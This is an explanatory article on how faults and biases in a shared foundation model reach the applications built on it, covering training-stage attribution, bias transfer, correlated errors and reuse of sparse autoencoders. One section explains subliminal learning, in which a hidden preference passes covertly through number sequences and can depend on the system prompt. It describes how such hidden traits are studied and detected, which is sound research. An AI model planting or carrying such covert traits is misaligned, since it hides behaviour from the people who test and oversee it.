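# Explaining applications built on a shared foundation model

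## What is there to explain when many applications share one model?

A foundation model is a neural network that a developer trains on broad data and that other people then turn into many different products. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. Most of the training needs no human labels, because the developer hides a word or cuts a text short, then adjusts the network until it predicts the missing text. A company that wants a chatbot or an image editor can save a lot of money by adapting such a model instead of training one from scratch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one open language model of moderate size took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

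Bommasani and colleagues use the term "homogenization" for the result, in which a wide range of products are built on a few models. Improvements and flaws in a foundation model can both spread to all the products built on it. The families of models derived from a single original have since grown very large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, and links each to its recorded parents. It describes IBM's Granite 3.1, which has one original and 146 descendants over five generations, as a fairly small family. Some of the descendants are fine-tunes (copies trained further) and others are quantizations (copies that store each number less precisely to save memory). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer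 of intermediaries who compress, retrain or repackage well-known models before they reach end users.

A fault in one of these products may therefore come from something one company added or from the shared model. A fault in the shared model concerns every product built on it.

### The parts of one assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop's customer-service assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a mattress when the shop's limit is 30. The assistant is built from typical parts.

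The applications are all built on a base model, which is the network as it stands after pretraining. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. For Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, this meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included very long documents. A base model continues the text it is given. Given a question about mattress returns, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce four more questions, like those on a web page of frequently asked questions.

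Post-training turns a base model into one that can converse. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. They may then use preference tuning, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Ettinger and colleagues made three variants from one Olmo 3 base model. Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base.

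The furniture shop starts with a post-trained model and trains it further on old chats between customers and support staff. This company fine-tune can change every weight in the network (the weights are the numbers that training sets), or it can leave them alone and add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra numbers. The shop also writes a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation and gives the assistant its name, tone and rules. When a customer asks something, a search program finds passages in the shop's help pages and pastes them into the model's input. Neither the system prompt nor these retrieved documents change any weights.

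The last component is an output filter, which checks the draft answer and can block or replace it. Some filters are simple word lists, but many are models themselves, with their own chain of parent models. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and they think people may use it for content moderation.

Any of these parts could have produced the 60 days, and the customer would see the same sentence in each case. Many shops on the web offer 60 days, so pretraining may have made it a likely continuation. Post-training may have favoured confident, accommodating replies. The old chats may date from a time when the shop did allow 60 days, the system prompt may contain a careless sentence, and the search program may have found an outdated help page. A filter that compared the answer with the current policy would have stopped it.

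### Base model and starting model

People in this field confusingly use "the base" for two different things. One is the base model as defined above, after pretraining and before any post-training. The other is the starting model, the checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) that an application developer starts from. The furniture shop's starting model is already a post-trained assistant.

Research papers use "base model" both for a model that has had no post-training and for any model that others fine-tune. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the "base model" for twelve fine-tuned checkpoints, although "Instruct" in the name means it has been post-trained. On Hugging Face, the tag that begins with "base_model" points to a model's immediate parent, which may itself be a fine-tune of a fine-tune. According to *We Should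 Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), fewer than 30% of the models there specify a parent. Longpre and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity when they counted downloads. If a user downloads model A, which was adapted from model B, they consider it valid to credit the download to either model.

The choice of earlier model determines what a comparison can show. Suppose an investigator compares the shop's fine-tuned model with its starting model and finds the same overconfidence in both. The shop's training is then not needed to explain it, but the overconfidence could have come from pretraining or from the post-training that turned the base model into the starting model. To separate those two, the investigator also needs the base model, which sometimes nobody outside the developer has. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no released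 base. Open families make the comparison possible. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, follows the Olmo 3 variants stage by stage from their common base.

Even a true base model can learn from more than raw web text. The middle part of Olmo 3's base training, for example, includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A habit of answering questions politely could therefore be present before what its developers call post-training begins.

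### Activations, directions, features and adapters

Some explanation methods look only at an application's inputs and outputs. Others examine the model's internals, which take a few technical terms to describe.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, called an activation. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed while the assistant is running. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers have found that some properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in that space.

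A simple way to find a direction for friendliness is to run the model on a hundred friendly replies and a hundred curt ones, average the activations at some layer within each group, and subtract the curt average from the friendly one. The difference, v, is a candidate direction. For a new activation x, if the product v·x is reliably higher when the text is friendly, then the direction tracks friendliness. If adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing makes its replies friendlier, the direction also controls it. A direction can track friendliness without controlling it, so careful studies test for both.

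That recipe requires the investigator to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching without a list. It is a small separate network that takes an activation x and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b), and then x̂ = Df + c,

where E, D, b and c are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list f is usually much longer than x, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero while keeping the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Each activation thus becomes a sum of a few features, and each feature has its own direction (a column of D). To label a feature, a person or another model reads the texts on which it is strongest and guesses what they have in common, perhaps "refund requests". The label remains a guess, and x̂ never matches x exactly, so some of what the model computes escapes the description.

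LoRA (low-rank adaptation) concerns weights. A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead froze W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

h = Wx + BAx.

B starts at zero, so at the beginning of training the adapted model behaves exactly like the starting model. In practice, a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), the number of trainable values for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs falls from d_in × d_out to r(d_in + d_out), where r is the rank, the width of the thin matrices. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a typical attention matrix is 12,288 by 12,288, or 150,994,944 numbers. At rank 4, B and A together hold 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers, 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's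 matrices, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes in all, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

LoRA is attractive for tracing a behaviour to its source because it keeps the shop's changes in a separate adapter, BA, and removing BA restores the starting model. But this separates only the weights, not their effects on behaviour. Later layers receive the sum of Wx and BAx, and a small contribution from the adapter may set off a long computation in weights that the shop never changed. The size of an adapter is therefore a poor guide to how much of an answer it accounts for.

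Removing or adding an adapter also requires the right W. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked three public adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Two had version 0.3 listed as their base and passed. The third, which had version 0.1 listed, failed and was left out of the merging experiment.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which do not produce their output token by token. To train one, the developer adds random noise to pictures, in amounts from faint to overwhelming, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the network estimates, typically over some tens of steps, until an image remains. A second network turns the user's words into numbers that guide every step. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. Fine-tunes and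 LoRA adapters attach to these networks much as they do to language models, and they are very common. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, the model with the most recorded children is an image generator, FLUX.1-dev.

### One model or many?

If the furniture shop, a bank and a hospital all build on the same starting model, studying that model once and applying the results to all three would be convenient. Bommasani and colleagues ask whether this works under the heading "one model–many models".

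The question arises first for different tasks within a single model. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic and translate English into French, and it seems unlikely that the weights behind one ability have much to do with the weights behind the other. A foundation model might be a single system that reuses a limited set of general mechanisms, or it might be more like a large collection of specialized models stored together. In the second case, an explanation of its behaviour on one task may not help explain its behaviour on any other. The problem appears even with small changes of wording. When a user asks GPT-3 to judge a film review, its accuracy differs depending on whether the user adds "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was".

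The same question applies to adaptations of the model. The more mechanisms they share, the more tractable they are to understand, because a shared mechanism needs to be described only once. To the extent that their mechanisms differ, each adaptation needs its own analysis, and there is what Bommasani and colleagues call "profound uncertainty" about the nature of each new one. They present this as a spectrum, and different mechanisms could fall at different points on it. For example, the circuitry that copies a number from a help page into an answer could survive every fine-tune in a family, while the circuitry that governs refusals changes with each.

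Two kinds of evidence bear on whether an explanation of one model holds for its relatives, but neither settles it. Laufer and colleagues found that models in one family resemble each other more than random pairs do, and that two fine-tuned siblings tend to be more alike than parent and child. But they compared metadata and documentation, such as licences, languages and task labels, and two models with identical tags can compute their answers differently. Interpretability research has concentrated on a few types of model, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as an open question whether conclusions carry over from one model family to another. That is a harder case than the furniture shop's, where the models are relatives that begin from the same weights. Shared weights make an explanation more likely to carry over, but somebody still has to test whether it does.

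Bommasani and colleagues also distinguish three levels of understanding a model, adapted from the vision scientist David Marr. With addition, for example, the first level is *what* the model can do, which researchers can test by giving it sums and counting the correct answers. The second is *why* it gave a certain answer, by which Bommasani and colleagues mean causes in the data, such as words in the prompt or examples of addition in the training text. The third is *how* it arrives at the answer, which concerns the internal mechanism and whether it amounts to addition or only correlates with it. Once researchers have found the mechanism, they can check whether the model also uses it for word problems about prices. An explanation of one answer does not justify conclusions about others. If a method highlights the horizontal stroke when a model reads a handwritten 7, people readily conclude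 that the model recognises all sevens by that stroke, which may be false.

The same report's chapter on fairness goes beyond the three levels. It separates *intrinsic* biases, which are properties of the foundation model, from *extrinsic* harms, which users suffer from a particular application. It calls for researchers to trace such harms to the foundation model or the adaptation, and then to individual sources within each, because ethical and legal responsibility depends on where the harm originated. The chapter, written in 2021, anticipates that this will need new technical work on causality and influence.

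### Three requests in one word

"Explain this answer" can accordingly be a request for quite different things. The table applies three of them to the mattress.

| Request | What the investigator changes | A possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which input mattered? | The customer's words, the system prompt or the retrieved text | Without one old help page, the answer becomes "30 days" |
| Which mechanism ran? | Activations or components inside the model | With certain components switched off, the model no longer copies numbers from retrieved text |
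| Which stage of building caused it? | The training history | Without the shop's fine-tune, the model follows the system prompt, which gives 30 days, and ignores the help page |

All three findings can be true of the same answer, but they suggest different repairs (deleting the page, intervening in the model, or retraining on newer chats). An engineer who has only one of the findings may well fix the wrong thing.

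Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers use much the same techniques to answer different questions. Whether they score input features, internal components or individual training examples, they rely on perturbation (changing something and observing the effect), gradients (calculating how sensitive the output is to a tiny change) or simple linear approximations of the model. Similar mathematics can produce a highlighted sentence, a list of neurons or a list of training documents, so a reader has to check which of these a given score describes.

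*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods, including all that use gradients, measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that their scores are causal only under assumptions that few studies state. Rerunning the assistant without the old help page tests the page's effect more directly, but the result applies only to the replacement that the investigator chose. An empty space, a current page and a page about sofas may each give a different result.

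The request about stages has the most recent formal definition. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how the model's behaviour would have differed if the updates of one training stage had not occurred. Write θ for the final weights, θ₋S for the weights that the same process would have produced with stage S skipped, and γ(x, θ) for any measure of behaviour on input x. The effect of the stage is

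τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋S).

If the assistant gives "60 days" with probability 0.8, and would have given it with probability 0.1 without the shop's fine-tune, the effect of the fine-tune is 0.7. This definition is clear, but it does not divide an answer into shares for each training stage. If pretraining and the old chats would each have been enough to produce "60 days", skipping the old chats changes nothing, so their effect is zero even though they taught this error. Skipping pretraining would leave a network that can hardly form a sentence, so pretraining has a large effect on almost any fluent answer. A finding about a training stage is therefore informative only when reported with the alternative that the investigator compared it to.

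### Whether large models resist explanation

Some researchers doubt that any of these requests can succeed for models as large as today's. Tan and Liu (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Barriers to Explaining Deep Foundation Models* that the difficulties come from the nature of the models and that better techniques will not remove them.

Tan and Liu give three reasons why large models are hard to explain. First, a model with hundreds of billions of weights can be in effectively unlimited states, while human concepts are finite, and most explanation tools are far smaller and simpler than the model. If a larger model is used as the explainer, somebody must then explain that model too. Second, models are sensitive to small changes. A slight rewording can change an answer, a model that learned "A is B" may fail to produce "B is A", and two training runs on the same data can end with different internals,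 yet most methods return one fixed explanation per input. Third, the influence of training data is hard to trace, because each example's effect depends on countless others and on the order in which they came. Tan and Liu conclude that trust should rest less on understanding the mechanism and more on extensive testing, monitoring and honest reporting of known failures.

This short position paper has no theorem or experiment of its own, and it establishes less than its title suggests. The argument from scale makes a convincing case that no person could hold a *complete* account of a model in mind, but the furniture shop does not need one. It can find out whether the answer changes when the old help page is gone by running the assistant twice, however many weights the model has. Sensitivity is a strong objection to offering a single highlighted sentence as "the reason", but a much weaker one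 to repeating a test over fifty rewordings and reporting how often the result held. Testing the finished product can show that the assistant misquotes the return period in, say, 4% of chats, but the shop cannot tell from that alone whether to correct its own data or complain to the model's developer. Bommasani and colleagues more cautiously left it to research to determine whether the opacity of foundation models is intrinsic.

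The argument about training data is probably the strongest of the three when applied to individual documents, though Tan and Liu say only that an exact calculation is "probably" out of reach. A question about a whole stage of training is coarser and may be easier to answer. Part of the difficulty comes from developers keeping their data private, rather than from the nature of neural networks. Outsiders can't trace an answer to data they can't see, but developers could change that by publishing it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, published the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage.

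## Which properties of the base model reach the application?

A company that builds on someone else's model wants to know which of the model's flaws will survive the adaptation. Most of the evidence concerns social bias, which researchers could already measure in both pretrained models and finished classifiers. They usually frame the question in terms of the *bias transfer hypothesis*, which Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) set out in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. It holds that stereotypes a language model absorbs in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. If that is right, a single repair by the model's developer could improve every product built on it, but otherwise each company has to look for the problem in its own data.

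### Early tests with fine-tuned models

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained by filling in hidden words, for two tasks. In one, it predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. In the other, it flagged toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

They measured bias before fine-tuning ("upstream") and again afterwards ("downstream"). For an occupation such as nursing, the upstream measure was

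log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he),

where p is the probability of a sentence such as "she is a nurse" and π is the probability of the same sentence with the occupation hidden. The downstream measure compared how often the classifier recognised nurses whose original biographies used "she" with how often it recognised those whose biographies used "he". Steed and colleagues then tampered with the upstream model. They added noise to its word vectors, ran a debiasing algorithm on them, or replaced all the weights with random numbers, as if pretraining had never happened. If bias travels from pretraining to the application, these changes should have altered the finished classifiers.

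Debiasing the base model mostly did not remove bias from the fine-tuned classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. In the unaltered model, upstream and downstream bias were correlated (0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments), but in a regression the fine-tuning data explained most of this. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the downstream ratio, while a cut of 0.3 in the upstream gap, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the regression with BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, and also found that the fine-tuning data mattered more.

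Pretraining still contributed to the bias. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the old pattern of bias disappeared only in the model without pretraining. The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and they suspect it had learned this from how people use the word on the web. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies hardly helped either, but Baksi and colleagues reduced the gap for every occupation, even in the pretrained model, by removing the 75 words whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she".

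Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, were more hopeful about upstream repair. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on group names such as "muslim". They then discarded the classification layer and fine-tuned the model again, without the penalty, on new examples. The final classifier correctly labelled as harmless 81.4% of harmless newspaper sentences that mention such groups, compared with 75.4% when neither round used the penalty. Using the penalty in the final training instead gave 84.1%. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because Jin and colleagues made their repair by fine-tuning, which can partly overwrite what came before.

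### What the new data never touches

Image classifiers gave a different answer. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a linear classifier that has weights w. One training step on an input x with label y changes the weights to

w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x,

where η is the step size and σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. Every change is a multiple of some training input. If a direction v is at right angles to all the fine-tuning inputs, then w·v keeps exactly the value it had after pretraining. A small dataset with no yellow squares in it, for instance, gives the classifier no reason to stop reacting to yellow squares.

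Salman and colleagues tested this on real networks by pasting a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for pretraining. They trained a model on the result and then fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no squares. The fine-tuned classifiers still made extra mistakes when a square appeared, though the effect was weaker when fine-tuning could change every layer than when it could change only the last. When the fine-tuning data had squares scattered through it at random, fine-tuning every layer removed the bias, but fine-tuning only the last did not. They also found a bias that nobody had planted. Models pretrained on ordinary ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, reacted to a round yellow shape that ImageNet models associate with tennis balls, while models trained on CIFAR-10 alone did not.

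The fine-tuning data probably explains the contrast with RoBERTa. Steed and colleagues' data was full of the associations they were testing, with over 400,000 biographies for occupations alone, so fine-tuning could have taught the model those associations anew. The yellow square was absent from the new data. A flaw in the base model may therefore be most likely to survive when the adaptation data is unrelated to it. By that reasoning, fine-tuning on the furniture shop's old chats would change what its assistant writes about mattresses but leave its stereotypes about surgeons mostly unchanged.

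### Adapting by prompt alone

Many applications use only a prompt, with no fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis in this setting on four models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The paper calls these "base models", but the versions used in the main experiments had all been instruction-tuned.

The gender test used 3,160 sentences from WinoBias, each with two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Grammar determines which one in half of the sentences, while in the rest the pronoun could refer to either. Sivakumar and colleagues measured *intrinsic* bias by having the model continue a text. They measured *adapted* bias by presenting the same problem as a multiple-choice question, either on its own (zero-shot) or after three worked examples (few-shot). In both cases, the bias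 for an occupation was the rate at which the model chose it when the pronoun was male, minus the rate when the pronoun was female. Using the same measure for both avoided a weakness of earlier work, which had often compared two different quantities.

Within each model, they then correlated intrinsic and adapted bias across 40 occupations and five random seeds. The correlation was at least 0.94 for all four models. On BBQ-lite, a question-answering test that covers other groups, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. Versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning gave similar results on the gender test, and their intrinsic biases correlated at 0.98 or more with those of the tuned versions. The pattern therefore seems to begin in pretraining.

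A correlation of this sort compares the pattern of gaps but doesn't measure their size, so it would still be 1 if every gap shrank by half. For Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% in free continuation to 9.9% with a zero-shot question. That is a large improvement for anyone using the application, but it hardly affects the correlation. (The published zero-shot figures for Mistral 7B match those for Llama 3 8B in every column, which looks like a copying error.) In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) added instructions to the prompt. Telling Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality lowered its average bias from 27.8% to 25.8%, and telling it to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8%. Across all four models, the correlation stayed at 0.92 or above.

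Stronger prompting methods reduced the bias in only some models. Asking Llama 3 8B to examine its answer for stereotypes and try again made the bias slightly worse. Replacing the loaded words with neutral placeholders before asking the real question cut that model's bias to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69. The same technique left the correlation at 0.93 for Falcon and 0.95 for Mistral. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried opening the prompt with a reversed stereotype, such as a claim that all flutists are men. This turned the correlation negative for the two Llama models and Mistral, but Falcon's remained at 0.87.

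### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Sivakumar and colleagues changed only the prompt, so they in effect tested the same network twice with differently worded problems, and it would be surprising if its associations had disappeared between tests. Fine-tuning changes the weights and adds a second body of data with its own biases. But the studies also differ in other ways, so it would be premature to conclude that bias survives prompting but not fine-tuning. The earlier studies used much smaller models that fill in blanks, and some may have missed a real connection because their upstream and downstream measures did not match.

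The high correlations also do not establish a cause, and Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that they do. The stereotypes in WinoBias follow American employment statistics, which are reflected in almost any large collection of English text, so two models with no common ancestry could both learn them. In Steed and colleagues' experiment, for example, the downstream biases of the pretrained occupation classifier correlated at 0.93 with those of a classifier that had no pretraining and learned its biases only from the biographies used to train both.

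Even if more biased foundation models had more biased applications, comparing them would not show that one bias causes the other, because developers' choices of data or post-training could explain both. To show a cause, an investigator has to change the bias in the foundation model, hold the adaptation fixed and see whether the application changes, as Steed and colleagues tried to do. Cross-tuning experiments, which fine-tune different pretrained models on the same data, extend this idea to the stages of training.

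### Subliminal learning

Sometimes a trait passes between models through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described this and called it *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The researchers give one copy of a model, the "teacher", a system prompt saying that it loves owls. They ask it to continue short sequences of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy, the "student", on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names owls.

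The fine-tuning method can greatly affect whether a student model picks up its teacher's traits. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with a rank 1 LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different models, and later controls mostly show the same result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen. An OLMo student trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats 1.7% of the time, against 1.5% before training, and none of the other five pairings showed convincing transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the comparison to a skill, letter counting. Its teacher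 had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions. A student built on the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting from those answers, and 32.5 points in a variant that trained only the attention weights. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.8% without training.

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason. A simplified version needs only a little algebra. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small update that gave it the trait. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by roughly JΔ, where J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that learns by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference takes a step of about ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that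 step and the teacher's update is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is a square and so cannot be negative. Whatever the input is, even a list of numbers, the step never leads away from the teacher's update, and usually it leads some way towards it. If the student starts from other weights, its sensitivities are different, and the gap between the outputs includes everything else that distinguishes the two models. Nothing then guarantees that imitating the teacher moves the student towards the trait.

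The argument covers only one small training step on the teacher's full outputs. In the usual experiment, the student sees only the numbers the teacher happened to produce, and the teacher's trait comes from a prompt instead of a weight update. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues more loosely that the connection between loving owls and favouring certain digits is more or less arbitrary, so only a network with the same connections can turn the digits back into a love of owls.

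Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They used small models for which they could separately vary the initial random weights and the order of the pretraining text. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives the results for Pythia, a family of open research models.

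| Teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the bottom row shows far more successes than chance would produce. But students usually learned much more from a teacher built on the same pretrained model, as would be the case for two applications with a common starting model. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing a pretrained model again gave by far the largest gain (9.6 points). Sharing only the random initial weights gave no more than sharing neither those weights nor the pretraining text. The strongest Pythia results across models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

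That advantage disappeared with another training method, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, testing models with up to several billion weights. Part of this transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities the student learns from include those for animal names.

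Researchers disagree about how reliably subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared with full fine-tuning and with adapters of very low or very high rank. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure at low ranks to badly chosen learning rates, and report that full fine-tuning can also transfer the trait but needs far more data. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the system prompt, which matters more to anyone who tests applications. They trained one student model on numbers under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. If the furniture shop trained its assistant on text from another product with the same starting model, the assistant could acquire a preference that nobody would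 notice in the text, and a test under a different system prompt might also miss it.

### The same mistake in many products

When several products share a flaw, they fail on the same cases. Suppose three employers each use a different screening product, and each product wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all three will reject a given good applicant one time in a thousand. If the products are all built on one model that misreads certain biographies, that can rise to one time in ten, even though each product's error rate is still 10%.

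*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On questions with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. The highest agreement quoted, 99.87%, was between a model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, although neither company had announced a connection. A customer who bought from both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing on questions that both models got wrong.

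Products that don't share a model may still fail together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from competing developers, forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, perhaps because the developers train on much of the same web text and use similar post-training. These correlations are less striking than they sound because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered "50%" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the training data.

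Both studies tested models, not finished products. Retrieved documents and filters could make two products built on the same model fail on different questions, or on more of the same questions if both companies buy the same filter. If the products adapt the model only through a prompt, the results of Sivakumar and colleagues give little reason to expect much variety. A recruitment tool and a tutoring program built that way on Llama 3 8B would probably both favour men for the same occupations, even if the companies behind them had no connection.

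## Can an explanation found in one model be reused for its descendants?

Tools for looking inside a model can take a lot of work to build. An SAE may need activations from hundreds of millions of tokens, and a probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from activations) usually needs labelled examples. If the furniture shop's fine-tuned assistant still works much like its starting model, the shop could reuse a tool that somebody has already built for the starting model.

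Researchers test this kind of reuse by building a tool on one model, the source, and applying it to another, the target. They need to compare its score with those of a *native* tool, built the same way on the target, and a control, such as a random direction. Suppose a probe carried over from the source recognises angry customers 80% of the time. That is a good result if a native probe scores 82%, but a poor one if the native probe scores 97%. If a random direction scores 79%, the carried probe is nearly worthless.

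### SAEs on chat models and fine-tunes

The early tests, from 2024, asked whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on models derived from it. A common score for an SAE's reconstruction x̂ of an activation x is the variance explained,

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1. One that always returned the average would score 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Researchers also replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model is running and measure how much its loss (its error in predicting the next token) rises.

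Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models and then swapped them. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE gave nearly the same loss as the chat model's own, though it needed more active features. A small Qwen model gave similar results, but the swap failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different. The swapped SAEs also failed on a few extremely large activations, less than 1% of the total, which they left out of their main scores. They repaired the Mistral SAE by training it on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train one from scratch.

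Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, applied base-model SAEs to two more specialised descendants.

| Model | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python | −10.27 | 4.21 |

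The Python model came from Gemma's chat version, on which the base SAE had already failed in the earlier test. Comparing the models' activations on the same text takes little compute and would have given some warning. Their average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.96 for the two Mistral models and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. Even in the Gemma pair, about 10% of the ordinary features that Kutsyk and colleagues sampled were active on much the same tokens in both models.

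The Mistral result is weaker than it looks, because Kutsyk and colleagues tested both models on the general text used to train the SAE. The mathematics model may differ most from its parent on mathematics problems, which people use it for. They also had no native SAE for either fine-tune, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.68 to 0.58 one would have recovered. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues question the usual explanation that these SAEs transfer because the activations are similar. They propose that the features stay relevant after fine-tuning while their distribution shifts.

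### Pruned models

Many descendants are compressed copies. Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

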